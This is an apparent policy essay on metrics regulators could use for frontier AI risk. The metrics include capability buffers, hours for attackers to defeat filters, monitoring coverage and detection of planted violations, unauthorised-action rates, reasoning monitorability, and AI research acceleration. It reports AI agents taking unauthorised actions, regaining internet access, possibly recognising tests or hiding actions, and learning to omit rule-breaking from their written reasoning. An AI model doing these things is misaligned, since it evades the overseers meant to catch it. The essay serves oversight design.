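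Better access does not always settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and much other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

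### A time buffer

A regulator can turn the distance into time, which is easier to act on. The figures in this example are invented. Alder must have a stronger safeguard in place once its models can do 8-hour tasks. Its best model manages 3 hours, and the length doubles every 4 months. The time left is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to come:

4 × log₂(8 / 3) ≈ 4 × 1.415 ≈ 5.7 months

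If the safeguard takes seven months to build, Alder is already more than a month late in starting it, and should have started when its model managed about 2.4 hours. Dividing the time available by the time needed gives 5.7 / 7, or about 0.8. This resembles a liquidity ratio, which compares the money a bank has available with the money it may have to pay out. A regulator could require Alder to keep this ratio above 1, or above 1.5 for a margin of safety.

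*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, which would change Alder's buffer by about half a month. But a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Alder's buffer could then be anywhere from less than a month, if its model's true horizon is 6.9 hours, to more than ten months, if it is 1.3 hours. The error would cancel out if the regulator had set the threshold using the same tasks, though the threshold might then correspond to the wrong level of danger.

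Models also improve in jumps. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after a model with a horizon of about five hours. The same jump from 3 hours would take Alder's next model to about 7 hours. A model can also complete some 8-hour tasks long before it completes half of them, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. These are reasons to start building the safeguard early, even if the buffer is wrong by several months, though an error that large makes it a poor reason to stop a release.

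### Hours needed to defeat the safeguards

A regulator can measure a model's protections instead of its danger, for example by counting the hours skilled attackers need to find a reliable way past its filters and monitoring. The unit is the same for every developer, and the regulator can check the result by hiring its own attackers. In 2026, FAR.AI measured cost instead of hours and found differences of more than a hundredfold between leading models, so this kind of measurement can separate strong safeguards from weak ones.

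The regulator should use the shortest time any team needs for a successful attack, because an average would be misleading. Suppose five teams need 40, 60, 90, 150 and 300 hours. The average is 128, but once the fastest team publishes its method, everybody else needs only minutes. The regulator should therefore measure again whenever a new method spreads. It should also allow for automated attacks, which replace an expert's hours with computing power.

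The hours measure protection against misuse by people. They are of little use for assessing the risk from a model that acts on its own, or from a thief who runs a stolen copy with no filter.

### Watching what models do

For a model that acts on its own, the corresponding figures are the share of its activity that the developer monitors, the share of violations in that activity that the monitoring catches, and the delay before somebody responds. If Alder monitors 98% of activity and catches 90% of the violations in it, it catches about 88% overall, provided that violations are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity. They may not be, because the unmonitored 2% could be the research team's experiments with its newest model, which pose most of the danger.

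The detection rate has to be measured with planted violations, because nobody can count the real ones that went unnoticed. An examiner could insert realistic break-in attempts into the records without warning and measure how many the developer finds and how quickly. METR has been developing ways to measure how well automated monitoring works. The detection delays published so far are all discouraging. The UK AI Security Institute took three days to detect its agents' attacks in July 2026, and OpenAI's monitoring flagged the break-in only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

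A regulator might also measure how often a model takes actions that nobody authorised. The institute's simulations produced rates from zero to 29.2% for different OpenAI models. Such rates are comparable only if the models face identical tasks, because a model is far more likely to take unauthorised actions when a task is impossible to complete honestly than when it is easy. If the rate falls, the model may be behaving better, recognising the test or hiding its actions more successfully.

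Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. To measure how much this helps, a tester could take runs in which a model is known to have broken a rule and compare how many a monitor catches with and without the written reasoning. If it catches 90% with the reasoning and 60% from the actions alone, the reasoning adds 30 percentage points. A fall in that gap from one model to the next would be an early warning. Developers don't yet share a definition of this measurement, and a high score may not last, because models may come to do more of their thinking without writing it down.

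### How much of the research AI does

If AI speeds up AI research, every other measurement on this list goes out of date faster. In Alder's example, a doubling time of two months instead of four would cut the buffer from 5.7 months to 2.8.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. But the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs the models. A company could therefore raise its overall rate just by giving agents more of the work they are good at. OpenAI also reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day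 in October, at list prices. That measures spending, so it would rise even if much of the work were useless.

METR measured the results of research instead. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and found that the company's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, with great uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at as much as 12 times. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person working faster does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

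An earlier Anthropic document had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that the company had not released, so a regulator's indicator that covers only public models will lag. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders cannot check its conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

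Even when there is a number, people may disagree about what it should trigger. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Cotra, of METR, as saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. A threshold is not much use as a trigger if a company can cross it without anyone being sure.

### Security, incidents and money

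A security level describes the strongest attacker that a company could keep out, from an amateur to a well-funded government. Developers rarely disclose enough for outsiders to assign one. A regulator could test a developer's security by sending a team to try to steal a model, but one failed attempt would show only that this team failed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission measures the security of reactors and keeps the details from the public, which would be a sensible precedent for AI.

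Incidents are easier to count, but the count goes up when a company looks harder or reports more honestly. A more informative measure is the time from the start of an incident until somebody notices it, contains it and fixes the cause. That measure can mislead if a company closes the incident after treating only a symptom. Operators at Davis-Besse kept cleaning the air coolers while the leak continued, and OpenAI's agents got back onto the internet the same day the company finished rebuilding the system they had used before.

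Insurance and money that a developer sets aside to pay for harm look most like bank capital. Both are measured in money, accountants can check them, and a law could require a minimum. They would give victims a better chance of compensation, and an insurer might demand better safeguards. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and a developer with ample cover could still have dangerous models.

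### Pairing risk with control

A safeguard that takes 40 hours to defeat may be ample for a weak model but useless for a strong one, so SaferAI pairs each threshold of danger, measured by a "key risk indicator", with a required strength of safeguard, measured by a "key control indicator". If the risk indicator reaches its threshold and the control indicator cannot reach its required level, Stelling and colleagues want the developer to pause development or deployment until the safeguards are strong enough.

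The levels should come from a risk model that lists the kinds of attacker and the steps each would take, and estimates how much the AI would help with each step and how much damage would follow. SaferAI chose to model AI-enabled cyberattacks first.

The table uses an invented example to show how the two indicators together affect the expected number of successful attacks a year. As in Alder's stress test, there are 1,000 attempts a year, and monitoring misses 10% of those that get past the filter. A filter that takes 20 hours to defeat stops 90% of attackers, one that takes 200 hours stops 99%, and one that takes 2,000 hours stops 99.9%.

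| Attacks that succeed once past all safeguards (risk indicator) | 20 hours to defeat | 200 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Under the same limit of 0.2 a year, 200 hours is enough for the weaker model. If a new model triples the attackers' chance of success, the same filter no longer meets the limit.

The numbers in real risk models are often expert guesses, so the required hours would be rough estimates. The industry is also far from doing this well. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, a developer that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 75% on governance but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the part that includes these pairs.

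### Which measurements could trigger action

The table applies the four tests to each candidate measurement. The last column gives the strongest response a regulator could now reasonably attach to a preset level.

| Measurement | Common unit | Inputs a regulator can check | Connection to harm | Response to a preset level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a capability threshold | Weak | Mostly | Indirect | Start building the next safeguard |
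| Hours to defeat safeguards | Hours | Yes, by repeating the attack | Fairly direct for misuse | Limit access |
| Monitoring coverage, detection and delay | Percentages and hours | Yes, by planting violations | Fairly direct | Suspend unmonitored use |
| Rate of unauthorised actions | Only on identical tasks | Yes | Uncertain | Ask questions |
| Readability of reasoning | None yet | Partly | Indirect | Ask questions |
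| Share of research done by AI | None yet | Partly | Indirect | Ask questions |
| Security level | Rough | Yes, by attempting a theft | Direct for theft | Order repairs after a successful attempt |
| Time to fix incidents | Hours | Partly | Fairly direct | Suspend the affected use after a deadline |
| Insurance or funds | Money | Yes | Pays only after harm | Require more cover |

Measurements of protection could trigger the firmest action, because examiners can test protection themselves. A regulator would have to use judgement to set the first levels, as the NRC did when it based its white levels on what most plants had achieved. It could still announce the levels in advance and raise them as it learned more. Putting questions to the developer is also useful if it must answer them in writing by a fixed date.

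None of these nine indicators measures the capacity to absorb losses as a capital ratio does. A bank's capital is available before a loss occurs, covers losses from any cause, and is in the same unit as the loss. A filter that helps against misuse does not prevent theft, and monitoring may limit the damage but cannot recall a stolen model. Insurance can pay to rebuild a hospital's computer system, but it cannot reverse a patient's death. Most of the capacity to absorb harm from AI lies outside the developer, for example in hospitals that can work without computers, so no ratio calculated from the developer's own records could measure it.

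### When a measurement becomes a target

Economists commonly object that any such figure stops measuring what it used to once people are rewarded for it (Goodhart's law). Banks game their risk weights in this way. Alder could train its filter against the attacks the regulator's testers tend to use, define "activity" so that its monitoring covers all of it, or close incidents early.

A model's written reasoning is the most fragile of these measurements. If a regulator penalised Alder whenever its model wrote about breaking a rule, Alder could train the model to stop writing about it. The model might still break rules, and the monitors would have lost their best chance of noticing. The regulator should therefore use the reasoning to find problems, but not penalise Alder for its content.

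Regulators could respond to Goodhart's law by rotating the tests, as they do with bank stress tests. But changing a test makes it harder to tell whether a better result comes from better safeguards or an easier test. Regulators could keep some tests fixed and change the rest, so that they can still compare results over time. If Alder did increasingly better on the fixed tests than on the new ones, that would suggest it was preparing for the fixed ones.

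Random sampling makes false reporting riskier. Suppose Alder has wrongly marked 5% of its incidents as fixed. An examiner who picks 60 at random and investigates them properly has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was wrongly marked. However, the examiner must sample from the complete records, and would still miss any incident the developer never recorded.

Regulators can also use several measurements with different weaknesses. Alder could make its filter very hard to defeat by blocking almost every request about computer security, but the number of legitimate requests refused would rise sharply. It could report few incidents, but planted violations would show whether it was failing to detect them. This works best when the figures come from different sources. If they all came from Alder's own logs, one falsified log could make every measurement look acceptable.
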